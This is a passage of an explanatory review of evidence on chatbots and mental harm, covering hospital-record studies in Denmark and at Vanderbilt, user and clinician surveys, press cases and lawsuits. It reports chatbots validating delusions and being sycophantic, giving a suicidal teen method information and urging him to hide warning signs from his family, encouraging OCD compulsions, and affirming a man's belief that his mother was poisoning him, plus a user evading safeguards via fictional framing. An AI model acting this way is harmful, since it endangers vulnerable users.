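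*The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 review that catalogued 26 apparent cases of psychosis during heavy chatbot use. Doctors tend to write up unusual patients, not heavy users who stayed well, so the count is a poor measure of how common such cases are. According to the review *Characterizing the spiral*, none of the cases proves a cause.

### The Danish records

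Hospital records also include patients whose cases no one would have published. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, searched such records with Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen. The OECD's monitor described this Danish study as evidence of direct harm.

*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a search of more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, written between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings supplied by ChatGPT, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of them read each note independently and discussed any disagreements.

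The researchers judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 of the 126 patients. The largest group was 11 patients whose delusions had worsened. In six cases, the chatbot appeared to worsen suicidal thoughts or the patient had asked it about self-harm. Five patients with eating disorders had used a chatbot to fixate on calories. A few others had worse mania or used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts.

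The notes also described constructive uses. Thirty-two patients had used a chatbot to learn about their symptoms, for informal talk therapy or for company, and another 20 for practical tasks. These judgments have the same weakness as those of harm, since a note that a patient finds ChatGPT comforting doesn't show that the patient got better. At least 36 of the 126 patients fall into none of these groups.

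For the 38 patients, the evidence is at the fourth level at most. The researchers read staff notes about the patients, not the chatbots' messages to them, and some patients might have deteriorated anyway. Aarhus University's *New research* says the study does not document a direct causal relationship. It also reports that notes of potential harm became more frequent over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. The records end before GPT-5's release, so they cannot show how patients fare with newer models.

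### The Vanderbilt records

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched a larger set of records for a narrower outcome. They used notes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, dated from December 2022 to April 2026, on 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. They searched the notes for AI-related keywords, kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, and discarded incidental matches by hand. That left 73 people, whom they sorted into three groups.

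| Group | Patients | Median age | In a first psychotic episode | Earlier psychiatric hospital stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | 28 | 27.5 | 17 (61%) | 16 (57%) |
| Neutral use | 17 | 29 | 3 (18%) | 14 (82%) |
| Delusions about AI, no documented use | 28 | 36.5 | 8 (29%) | 22 (79%) |

"AI psychosis" here means chatbot use that the raters judged to have worsened psychosis. "Neutral" use includes asking ChatGPT for recipes. People in the last group had delusions involving AI, but their notes did not mention chatbot use. Psychotic patients had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed, so it makes sense to keep this group separate. Counting every psychotic patient whose notes mention AI would have produced 73 cases instead of 28.

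Some patients may be in the wrong group, because a person with delusions about AI may have used a chatbot without anyone writing it down. The raters agreed on 86.1% of classifications, and a third person settled the rest. The raters therefore read the notes in much the same way, but a wrong or incomplete note could have misled them all.

An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, calls AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon". The records support this if it means that clinicians occasionally see patients whose psychosis seems to worsen with chatbot use, but they don't show that those patients would have been better off without the chatbot.

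### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author and object

Bergson and colleagues also classified each of the 28 patients' cases under one of four roles that a chatbot can play in psychosis. The roles come from a paper by Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and the psychiatrist John Torous, who explains them in Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026).

| Role | What it means | Vanderbilt patients |
|---|---|---|
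| Catalyst | The chatbot sets off new symptoms in someone who was previously healthy | 3 |
| Amplifier | It worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Co-author | It develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| Object | It becomes the focus of the delusion | 6 |

The raters placed one patient in none of these.

Torous illustrates the object role with a person developing schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. In the amplifier example, a patient is managing an existing illness well until a chatbot romance keeps them up at night and away from other people. For the co-author role, Torous cites a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot encouraged his plan.

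A chatbot can have several roles in one patient's case. Ms. A had no history of psychosis, which suggests that ChatGPT was a catalyst, but she already had other psychiatric conditions and was short of sleep, which suggests that it was an amplifier. She also believed that ChatGPT was testing her, which makes it an object of her delusions. The Vanderbilt raters had to choose one role per patient, and they agreed 83.3% of the time.

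They had to make that choice without chat logs, which may explain why they found no co-authors. A clinician can easily note that a patient has been discussing a secret mission with ChatGPT, but someone has to read the conversation to find out whether the chatbot invented parts of the mission. The donated logs that Moore and colleagues studied contain many exchanges in which user and chatbot built up a delusion together, so the lack of such cases at Vanderbilt is weak evidence that they are rare among patients.

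The number of catalyst cases is also uncertain. To call a chatbot a catalyst, raters must decide that the person was healthy beforehand, but early psychosis often goes unnoticed, so the first recorded symptom may not have been the first. The three catalyst cases could include people who were already becoming ill, and the 18 amplifier cases could include people who would have stayed well without the chatbot.

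### Why first episodes stand out

Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in either of the other groups. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Chatbots will offer an explanation at any hour, and Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that such people are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026).

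People can have other psychiatric illnesses before their first episode of psychosis. Twenty-five of the 28 had a history of taking psychiatric medication, and 24 had received outpatient treatment. Ms. A had also been in treatment for depression and anxiety before she became psychotic.

Another possible explanation is that doctors investigate a first episode more thoroughly. When someone becomes psychotic for the first time, doctors and relatives look for anything that changed in the preceding weeks, and heavy chatbot use stands out. Doctors may attribute a relapse in someone who has had schizophrenia for 15 years to the known illness and never ask about chatbot use. Patients in long-term care also have many routine appointments at which a harmless mention of ChatGPT can enter the notes, which would lower the share of first episodes in the neutral group.

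The 61% is the share of AI psychosis patients who were in a first episode, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot made first-episode patients worse. To calculate that, researchers would need to know how many patients at Vanderbilt had a first episode during those years and how many of them used chatbots.

### What 0.07% and 0.013% measure

The Danish rate was 38 cases among about 54,000 patients, which is 0.07%, or roughly one in 1,400. The Vanderbilt rate was 28 cases among 215,712 patients, which is 0.013%, or roughly one in 7,700.

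| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Who is in the denominator | Patients of psychiatric services | Everyone who received mental health care |
| What counted as a case | Potential harm of any psychiatric kind | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis in a patient with a psychotic disorder |
| Cases | 38 | 28 |
| Share of patients | 0.07% | 0.013% |

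The Danish rate is more than five times the Vanderbilt rate, mostly because the studies counted different outcomes. Only 11 of the Danish cases involved worsened delusions, the outcome closest to Vanderbilt's. Those 11 cases are 0.02% of the 54,000 patients, about one and a half times the Vanderbilt rate. With so few cases, the remaining difference may be due to chance or to differences between the patients in the two studies.

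Neither rate measures the risk to chatbot users, because both denominators include people who never used one. The Danish notes may also miss much of patients' chatbot use. They mention chatbots for only 0.2% of patients, whereas 30.1% of patients in the German outpatient survey by Diel and colleagues, when asked directly, said they had consulted one about their mental health. The German survey took place later and with different patients, so the true Danish figure was probably lower than 30%, but surely much higher than 0.2%.

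If one in ten of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, the 38 cases would make up 0.7% of those 5,400 users, ten times the rate for all patients. If three in ten had used one, the share would be about 0.2%. The true risk could lie outside this range, because the notes may have missed some harmed patients and included others who would have become worse anyway.

The Vanderbilt denominator is also broader than Bergson and colleagues suggest. They describe their 0.013% as conditional on a psychosis diagnosis, but only the 28 cases had to have one. The 215,712 patients in the denominator include people treated for depression, anxiety and other conditions. If 5% of them had a psychotic disorder (a made-up figure for illustration), the 28 cases would be 0.26% of the patients with psychotic disorders, or about one in 385.

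Bergson and colleagues also write that their Vanderbilt estimate "converges with" OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, but these figures measure different things. OpenAI counted signs of illness, whether or not a chatbot had made anyone worse, while the Vanderbilt figure is a share of patients over more than three years. The Danish figure is also 0.07%, but that match is a coincidence.

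### How detection bias distorts the rates

Detection bias can make a rate from hospital notes too low or too high. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 use chatbots. Over a year, 40 of these users get worse, 10 of them because of the chatbot, so the true yearly risk to a user is 1%. Clinicians record chatbot use for 20 of the 40 who get worse and for 48 of the 960 who do not.

A researcher who searches the notes finds 68 chatbot users, 20 of whom got worse. If all 20 are counted as harmed, the estimated risk is 29% of the 68 known users, which is far too high, or 0.2% of all 10,000 patients, which is far too low. The Danish estimates also depend on the denominator, since the 38 patients are 30% of those whose notes mention a chatbot but 0.07% of all patients.

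There is good evidence that clinicians miss chatbot use. Kahlon and colleagues report that clinicians do not yet routinely ask new patients about it and that patients rarely bring it up. In the student survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 35 of 42 chatbot users who were or had been in therapy had not told their therapist. Some young people hide their use even though they have a doctor they could tell. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 27.7% of those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% of all respondents.

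The case reports show how easily this happens. The 19-year-old's doctors learned about Noah from a peer-support worker, and the 13-year-old's parents found her messages only after taking her phone. The Danish keyword search would also have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini or Claude, and neither study could count people who never sought care. Østergaard calls the Danish cases "the tip of the iceberg". It is plausible that many cases were missed, but nobody has measured how many.

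Other errors inflate the rates. A clinician who has read about AI psychosis may ask about chatbots only when a patient has strange beliefs, and may then blame the chatbot for an illness that was already developing. The choice of hospital can also inflate a rate. According to Psychiatric News, the Vanderbilt clinicians began their study after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. If other hospitals saw no such rise and so did no study, Vanderbilt's rate would be higher than the national one.

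Such patients were uncommon even at Vanderbilt. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, or about one a month across a large medical center. An individual psychiatrist could easily see none, which fits Torous's remark that the wave of patients he expected never came.

### Asking every patient

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if clinicians asked all their patients about chatbots. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose adding a "technological history" to psychiatric assessments. Shah and Morrin suggest asking which models patients use, how often and for what purpose, and how this affects their work and relationships. The German clinic has shown that a short version is practical. It put the question in a routine questionnaire, and 812 of 1,048 patients answered.

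Clinicians would also have to ask patients who are doing well about chatbot use. If they asked only patients with new delusions, they would find more cases but not learn how many people use chatbots without trouble. They would need to record use separately from any judgment that it caused harm, so that researchers could compare users with similar patients who don't use chatbots.

Au Yeung and colleagues consider whether AI psychosis should become a separate diagnosis. The Danish and Vanderbilt teams counted different things, and an agreed definition would help researchers avoid that. But Au Yeung and colleagues note that doctors can record chatbot use as a contributing factor under existing diagnoses, and that the name implies a cause nobody has proved. A new diagnosis could also worsen detection bias, because clinicians who know the label may start applying it to any psychotic patient who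 uses ChatGPT.

Better records would still leave out patients' conversations with chatbots. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. They could then check whether a patient's symptoms began before or after the chatbot first endorsed a delusion.

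## Reports and surveys from users, families and clinicians

Hospital records leave out people who never saw a psychiatrist, or who saw one but never mentioned the chatbot. Charities, journalists and researchers have reached some of them by asking users, families and therapists directly. People who respond to appeals for accounts of harm describe psychosis, lost jobs and deaths, but in most surveys of ordinary users, a majority find chatbots helpful.

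### The Human Line Project's 185 accounts

The Human Line Project, the support group that also gave chat logs to Moore and colleagues, put a form on its website for people who believed a chatbot had harmed their own or someone else's mental health. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the responses from August 2025 to February 2026. Removing duplicates and responses with too little detail left 185 accounts, 95 written by users and 90 by relatives, partners and friends. The chatbot was ChatGPT in 68.1% of the accounts and Character.AI in 8.1%.

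Two raters with clinical experience read each account and marked each item on a list as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. Hamilton Morrin, who led the study, settled their disagreements. The results count only items marked "present". Delusions were described in 102 accounts (55.1%), and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Across all the accounts, 39 people had gone into hospital and 31 had lost a job. Relatives or others reported four deaths by suicide.

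The raters agreed much better on events than on states of mind. They agreed perfectly on deaths by suicide (kappa 1.00) and well on hospital admissions (0.74). Agreement was lower on whether the person had delusions (0.52), whether the chatbot had validated beliefs (0.52) and whether this was the person's first mental illness (0.35). Morrin had to settle the delusion rating for nearly three in ten accounts. A few paragraphs written months later often don't show how firmly someone held a belief, so other raters could easily have counted somewhat more or fewer than 102.

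The lowest kappa, 0.27, was for harm to others, even though the raters agreed on 93.5% of accounts. Very few accounts mentioned such harm, so two raters who nearly always chose "not mentioned" would have agreed about 91% of the time by chance.

Nobody checked the accounts against medical records or chat logs, so they are claims of harm after use, the fourth level of evidence. The study calls them a preliminary signal. The head of the Human Line Project is one of the study's authors, and two others receive funding from OpenAI for separate research.

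Most of the 86 accounts that gave a date put the start of the harm between April and September 2025. For much of that time, ChatGPT's main model was GPT-4o, now retired. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April 2025 OpenAI admitted an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and ChatGPT began drawing on earlier chats. The timing is weak evidence that either change contributed to the harm, because use was growing and a form that opened in August 2025 would attract people with recent troubles.

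### Why users and relatives described different things

The users and the relatives wrote about different cases, and they emphasized different problems.

| Described in the account | Users (95 accounts) | Relatives and others (90 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
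| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |

Some of these gaps come from the form. The relatives' version included direct questions about whether the person had become isolated and whether they had called the AI conscious or alive, but none about earlier diagnoses, so the 8.9% counts only relatives who happened to mention one. This also distorts the combined figure. More than half of the users reported a diagnosis, but the study's figure for earlier mental illness across all accounts is 32.4%, which could make it seem that most of these people had been well before.

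Relatives and users also see different parts of what happens. A wife can see that her husband has stopped meeting his friends, but she may never read what the chatbot wrote to him. He has read every reply, but if he has lost insight, he can't recognize his beliefs as a symptom and won't report them as one. The users who filled in the form had at least come to believe that the chatbot had harmed them.

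Morrin and colleagues suggest that relatives may also have reported more severe cases. That is probably true of the deaths, which only other people could report. But hospital admissions were about equally common in both groups, as were involuntary admissions (8.4% and 8.9%), so a general difference in severity is unlikely to explain the large gap in isolation.

### Most users did not report seeking therapy

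Only 34 of the 185 accounts (18.4%) mentioned emotional support or mental health as a reason for using the chatbot. People also used it for company, creative projects, advice, work and study. This suggests that much of the reported harm began in conversations that users would not have called therapy.

The 18.4% is too low because the relatives' form had no question about why the person had used the chatbot. The share was 30.5% among users and 5.6% among relatives. Companionship was a reason for 31.6% of users, and some gave both reasons. Between 38% and 68% of users gave neither, depending on how many gave both.

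A person's first reason for opening the app may also be a poor guide to how they used it later, as Yang and colleagues' interviews showed. An account that mentions only a writing project could leave out months of late-night confiding.

Even with the higher figure, most users in this collection did not mention emotional support. A law that covered only products sold as therapy would do little for them.

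### Cases in the press

Press coverage shows a similar pattern. In Chung and colleagues' review of news stories, 39 articles portrayed the chatbot as a companion or friend, 12 as a romantic or sexual partner, and one as something like a therapist.

The team searched Google News in English and French for terms such as "AI chatbot psychosis" and screened the first 100 results for each query. Of 214 articles, 71 described a specific person whose mental health had worsened around the time they used a chatbot. Those 71 articles covered 36 cases. The search allowed anything published since November 2022, but every article that qualified appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, so earlier cases may be missing.

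The review's percentages are easy to misread because they are percentages of articles, not cases. Its summary gives suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases" (57.4%), but there were only 36 cases in total, so the 61 must be articles. Ten articles about one teenager's death would count ten times. The review does not give the number of separate suicides. Its discussion mentions only "at least 3 cases" of suicide or attempted suicide that relatives or clinicians partly blamed on a chatbot.

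Newspapers also choose which cases to cover. Of the 45 articles with information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Reporters can get names, documents and chat excerpts from a lawsuit, but they have very little to work with when someone recovers quietly from a delusion. This probably helps explain why 19 of the 21 articles about minors involved a death.

The articles were more careful about cause than their headlines might suggest. Of the 61 articles that the team coded for causal language, 33 used "alleged" and five used "caused". But only four of the 71 mentioned another possible explanation, and 38 gave no information about the person's psychiatric history. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 articles, and police or medical documents in one. Press reports can therefore show that a chatbot gave a bad reply, if the excerpt is genuine, but readers can rarely tell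 from them whether the person was already ill.

### What therapists and psychiatrists have seen

In January 2026 the New York Times reported what more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists had told it about patients' use of AI chatbots. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that their experiences were overwhelmingly negative, though they described some benefits, such as practising skills between sessions. A Vanderbilt psychologist had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions grew after long conversations with a chatbot. A forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies, and in two of them chatbot use had intensified delusions before the crime.

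The inquiry adds cases that no journal has published, but it also repeats some published ones. One clinician described a health worker who believed her dead brother was communicating with her. She is almost certainly Ms. A from Pierre and colleagues' case report. The Vanderbilt psychologist's patients may also be among the 28 that Bergson and colleagues found in that hospital's records. Someone could also have both filled in the Human Line Project's form and spoken to a reporter, so adding up cases from different sources would count some people more than once.

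Clinicians with a striking case have more reason to talk to a newspaper than those with nothing to report. Professional bodies have reduced this selection bias by surveying their members or a random sample of the profession. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports an April 2026 survey of 1,242 American psychologists. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed patients feeling supported or validated, and 41% had patients who used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. But 36% had seen some dependency, and 15% had seen patients develop distorted thinking or delusions.

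The 15% is a share of psychologists, not patients. Suppose 100 psychologists each have 20 patients who use chatbots, and 15 of the psychologists have each seen one patient develop delusions. That would be 15 patients out of 2,000, or 0.75%. The survey had no question about what the chatbots had written, and "distorted thinking" is much broader than delusion, since therapists also use the term for the ordinary pessimism of depression. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey. If those worried about chatbots were more likely to respond, 15% is too high even as a share of psychologists.

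The same survey found that 97% of psychologists thought chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs. This is an opinion about what might happen, so it belongs at the first level of evidence, though headline writers could easily confuse it with the 15%.

The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) surveyed 2,980 of its members in September 2025. Of these therapists, 28% said clients had reported unhelpful guidance from AI, and 19% reported children receiving harmful mental health advice. Their examples included chatbots that told people with obsessive-compulsive disorder to continue their compulsions, which can bring relief for an hour but strengthen the disorder. A satisfaction survey would probably miss this failure because the user feels better. Therapists compete with free chatbots, so their general views on chatbots deserve more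 caution than their concrete examples.

The British mental health charity Mind reported in *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) that it had received no safeguarding concerns about AI before 2026, but that AI accounted for nearly 10% of all concerns between January and early July that year. The report doesn't give the number of concerns, so this could mean five people or 500. Some of the rise may have occurred because staff and callers had learned to mention chatbots.

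### Surveys that did not look for harmed people

The surveys of ordinary users cover a different group, people who have used a chatbot for support, whatever the outcome. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 91.7% of the young Americans who had sought advice from a chatbot rated it helpful. RAND describes the question as covering advice or help when "feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed", which includes a bad day at school as well as serious illness.

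Surveys can also miss harm if they don't offer it as an answer. In an earlier survey in the same series, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (2025), 31 users called the advice very helpful, 73 somewhat helpful and eight not helpful. There was no answer for "harmful", so the results can't distinguish a teenager whom the advice made suicidal from one who simply found it unhelpful.

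The German outpatient survey by Diel and colleagues had the same limitation. It asked patients whether they had ever used a chatbot in a personal crisis, and they could answer "no", "yes and helpful" or "yes but not helpful". About two-thirds of those who had used one in a crisis found it unhelpful, though patients rated their general experience of using chatbots for mental health at an average of 59 on a scale from 0 to 100. Patients may also value uses that harm them. Four patients with eating disorders wrote that they used chatbots for things like counting calories or planning weight loss, and a patient with bulimia could truthfully rate a weight-loss plan as useful.

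Two British polls asked about harm. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports one of them, a nationally representative poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over from autumn 2025. Of those who had used a chatbot for their mental health, 66% found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11% said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, and 9% said it had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

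The psychosis figure is hard to believe. Since 37% of the sample had used chatbots this way, it would mean that chatbots had triggered or worsened psychotic symptoms in about one in 25 British adults. The same share of users, 11%, said the chatbot had made them more anxious or depressed, though ordinary anxiety should be far more common than psychosis. A small rate of careless or mistaken answers could produce this result. If 1% of the roughly 740 users had really become more psychotic, that would be seven people. If 10% of the others ticked the box carelessly or because they misunderstood the question, they would add another 73, bringing the total to about 11% of users.

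AXA UK's *AXA Mind Health Report finds the UK ranks as having the worst* (2026) gives the British results of AXA's international survey. In the UK, 57% found AI's mental health advice helpful, 43% were dissatisfied, and 27% said some recommendations had led them to "engage in harmful behaviour", which could mean anything from skipping a meal to self-harm. According to Euronews (2026), the full survey covered 19,000 adults in 18 countries in January and February 2026, and 45% were dissatisfied with the advice. AXA sells health insurance that includes access to human professionals, so it has some interest in the result.

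The most informative survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), had separate questions about how people felt and what the chatbot had done. The participants were 202 American adults recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. All had had a recent mental health problem and had used a chatbot for support in the past year. About half had had suicidal thoughts in that time. Of the participants, 74.8% said the conversations were helpful or relieving often or very often. Only six (3.0%) said they were harmful, destabilizing or made things worse that often.

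Yet 54.0% of respondents reported that a chatbot had encouraged or normalized a harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people or professionals, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The two results are compatible because the 54.0% includes anyone who received even one such reply, while the 3.0% includes only those who often found the conversations harmful. People may also forgive an occasional bad reply from something that usually comforts them.

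These behaviours were more common among people who were more seriously ill. They occurred in 44.1% of participants without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% of those with them, and 19 of the 21 who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital during the past year. How often people used chatbots made no clear difference. Varadarajan and colleagues also found that people with suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits as the others but more dependence and more harmful experiences, a difference that an average across all users would hide.

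The survey cannot show why. Chatbots may respond worse to people in severe distress, as many of the scripted tests suggest, or these people may raise riskier subjects, which gives the chatbot more chances to fail. They may also remember bad replies better. The survey asked about ungrounded beliefs, but a person who still believes a delusion would not call it ungrounded.

| Survey | Whose answers | Benefit | Harm |
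|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2025 | Americans aged 12 to 21 who had sought advice | 91.7% somewhat or very helpful | No figure |
| Mental Health UK, 2025 | British users aged 16 and over | 66% beneficial | 11% psychotic symptoms, 9% self-harm or suicidal thoughts |
| AXA UK, 2026 | British adults | 57% helpful | 27% led to harmful behaviour |
| Diel and colleagues, 2025–26 | German outpatients who had used a chatbot in a crisis | 32.2% helpful | No such answer offered |
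| Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026 | American users with recent mental health problems | 74.8% often or very often helpful | 3.0% often or very often harmful |

The figures in the harm column range from 3% to 27% because the survey questions differ, so averaging them would be meaningless. The first four surveys cover any chatbot and don't separate results by model version, so they cannot show whether newer models help or harm more people than older ones.

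### How most users can be satisfied while some come to serious harm

Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot for support. It helps 90,000 of them, and 50 become severely ill partly because of it. An appeal for stories of harm might draw responses from 30 of those 50 and none of the satisfied users. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen users would find about 900 satisfied users and probably none of the 50. A reader could conclude from the stories that chatbots are very dangerous, or from the survey that they are safe.

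The available surveys are small enough to miss even fairly common harms. RAND's 2025 survey included roughly 190 young people who had sought advice from a chatbot. If RAND had asked them about hospital admissions caused by chatbots and found none, the true rate could still have been about 1.6%. Among the 8.2 million young people who RAND estimates use chatbots this way, that rate would mean about 130,000 admissions.

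A larger survey would solve that problem but would still miss people who have died, and people in locked wards are unlikely to fill in an online questionnaire for a small payment. People in the middle of a delusion may answer, but the favourable ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude suggest that they may well choose "very helpful". The gap in reports of lost insight suggests that their relatives might disagree, but none of these user surveys asked relatives.

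Researchers could recruit people before anything has gone wrong, ask each to name a relative or friend, and contact both every few months. If a participant stopped replying, the relative or friend could explain whether the participant had lost interest, gone into hospital or died. Such a study would need many thousands of users to find enough severe cases, but it would count satisfied and harmed people in the same group, which neither the appeals nor the existing surveys can do.

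## Deaths and lawsuits

Researchers can read a private chat history only if someone agrees to share it, but a court can order a company to hand one over. Lawsuits can therefore produce detailed evidence of what a chatbot wrote to someone who later died. But so far, most of what the public has seen comes from opening court filings, in which lawyers present the facts that help their side.

### What court documents establish

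A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the person suing describes what happened and which laws the defendant allegedly broke. Their lawyers can quote 20 messages from a history of thousands, and nobody has tested the account when newspapers first report it. Accurate quotations can still show that a model failed in real use, but not how typical the failure was.

A defendant may first ask the judge to dismiss the case. In deciding, the judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and considers only whether the law would allow such a claim. A headline saying that a judge "allowed" a lawsuit over a chatbot death therefore doesn't mean that the judge found the chatbot at fault.

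The defendant's answer admits or denies each allegation and adds defences. The answer can be as selective as the complaint, but an admission ends the dispute over that fact. Each side can then demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. A complete chat log, checked against the company's records, is strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote and when, but weaker evidence about events in the user's life.

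Many cases end in a settlement. A company may want to avoid an expensive or embarrassing trial, and a family may feel unable to go through one. Settlements usually include no admission of fault, so they don't establish cause, and they can keep the full logs from becoming public. A verdict is more informative because a judge or jury has heard both sides and decided whether the claim is more likely true than not. However, it covers only one case, and a higher court can overturn it.

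### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Adam had been using ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. His parents say he started using it for schoolwork in September 2024 and began confiding suicidal thoughts to it that November.

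The parents found the conversations on his phone and used them as evidence. By their account, ChatGPT at first encouraged Adam to think positively, but from January 2025 it gave him information about suicide methods. It repeatedly advised him to seek help but several times discouraged him from talking to his parents. When he wrote that he wanted his family to notice a warning sign and step in, it urged him to keep the sign hidden. If the full log confirms that exchange, ChatGPT's reply was a grave failure by any clinical standard.

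The parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and nobody acted, and that OpenAI weakened its safeguards before releasing GPT-4o. Either allegation would have to be checked against OpenAI's internal records, because Adam's chats can't settle it. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* claims both strict product liability and negligence, and only the negligence claim requires them to prove that OpenAI was careless.

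OpenAI responded in a court filing on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said it "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm, including suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. The company also said he had found information about suicide elsewhere, got around safeguards by saying he was creating a fictional character, and broken the terms of use.

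Adam might have died even without ChatGPT if he had been suicidal for years and had other sources of information. Whether he broke the terms of use matters for deciding who is responsible, but not for deciding whether the replies affected him. The 100 referrals don't contradict the parents' account, since ChatGPT could have recommended help many times and also discouraged him from telling his family, which would be a failure in a human therapist.

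OpenAI's account of Adam's earlier life also relies on what he told the chatbot. For example, he wrote that he had reached out to people he trusted and they had ignored him. The log is good evidence that he felt ignored, but the people around him might remember those conversations differently.

The case remained undecided in December 2026. It is one of a group of lawsuits that a single San Francisco judge is handling together.

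### Sewell Setzer III

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is an earlier case about a companion chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he had used Character.AI since April 2023 and had become intensely attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Her lawsuit accuses the company of marketing a dangerous, untested product without adequate safeguards.

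The logs reportedly show romantic and sexual role play and messages in which Sewell expressed suicidal thoughts. In the last conversation, the character asked him to "come home". *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a forensic psychiatry journal, says that with those words the chatbot "appears to have encouraged his suicide" instead of ending the chat and directing him to crisis services. The editorial cites a newspaper article for the transcripts, so it is not independent confirmation of them.

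In hindsight, "come home" may read as an invitation to die, but within the role play it could have meant a reunion. On either reading, the chatbot failed if it continued a romance with a suicidal child and offered no help. The ambiguity matters more for whether the message caused Sewell's death, because nobody can ask him how he understood it.

Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the case, saying she was "not prepared" to accept that argument at that stage. Campbell (2025) reported in *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* that Garcia could also pursue Google for helping to develop Character.AI. The judge did not need to decide what had caused Sewell's death to make these rulings.

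In January 2026, news outlets reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. A settlement would not determine whether the chatbots caused the alleged harm.

### Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in their Connecticut home and then died by suicide. He had talked to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for several months and had been posting videos about chatbots since October 2024.

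Soelberg published many of his conversations with ChatGPT on YouTube and Instagram, so they were public before anyone sued. ChatGPT assured him that he was sane and put his risk of delusion at "near zero". It accepted his delusional claim that his mother, who lived with him, had tried to poison him, and it said a restaurant receipt contained symbols connected to her and to a demon.

However, Soelberg chose which conversations to post and may have left out replies that challenged him. The conversations described in news reports show ChatGPT agreeing that his mother was a threat, not urging him to kill her. Police reports of his heavy drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts also began in late 2018, years before ChatGPT existed.

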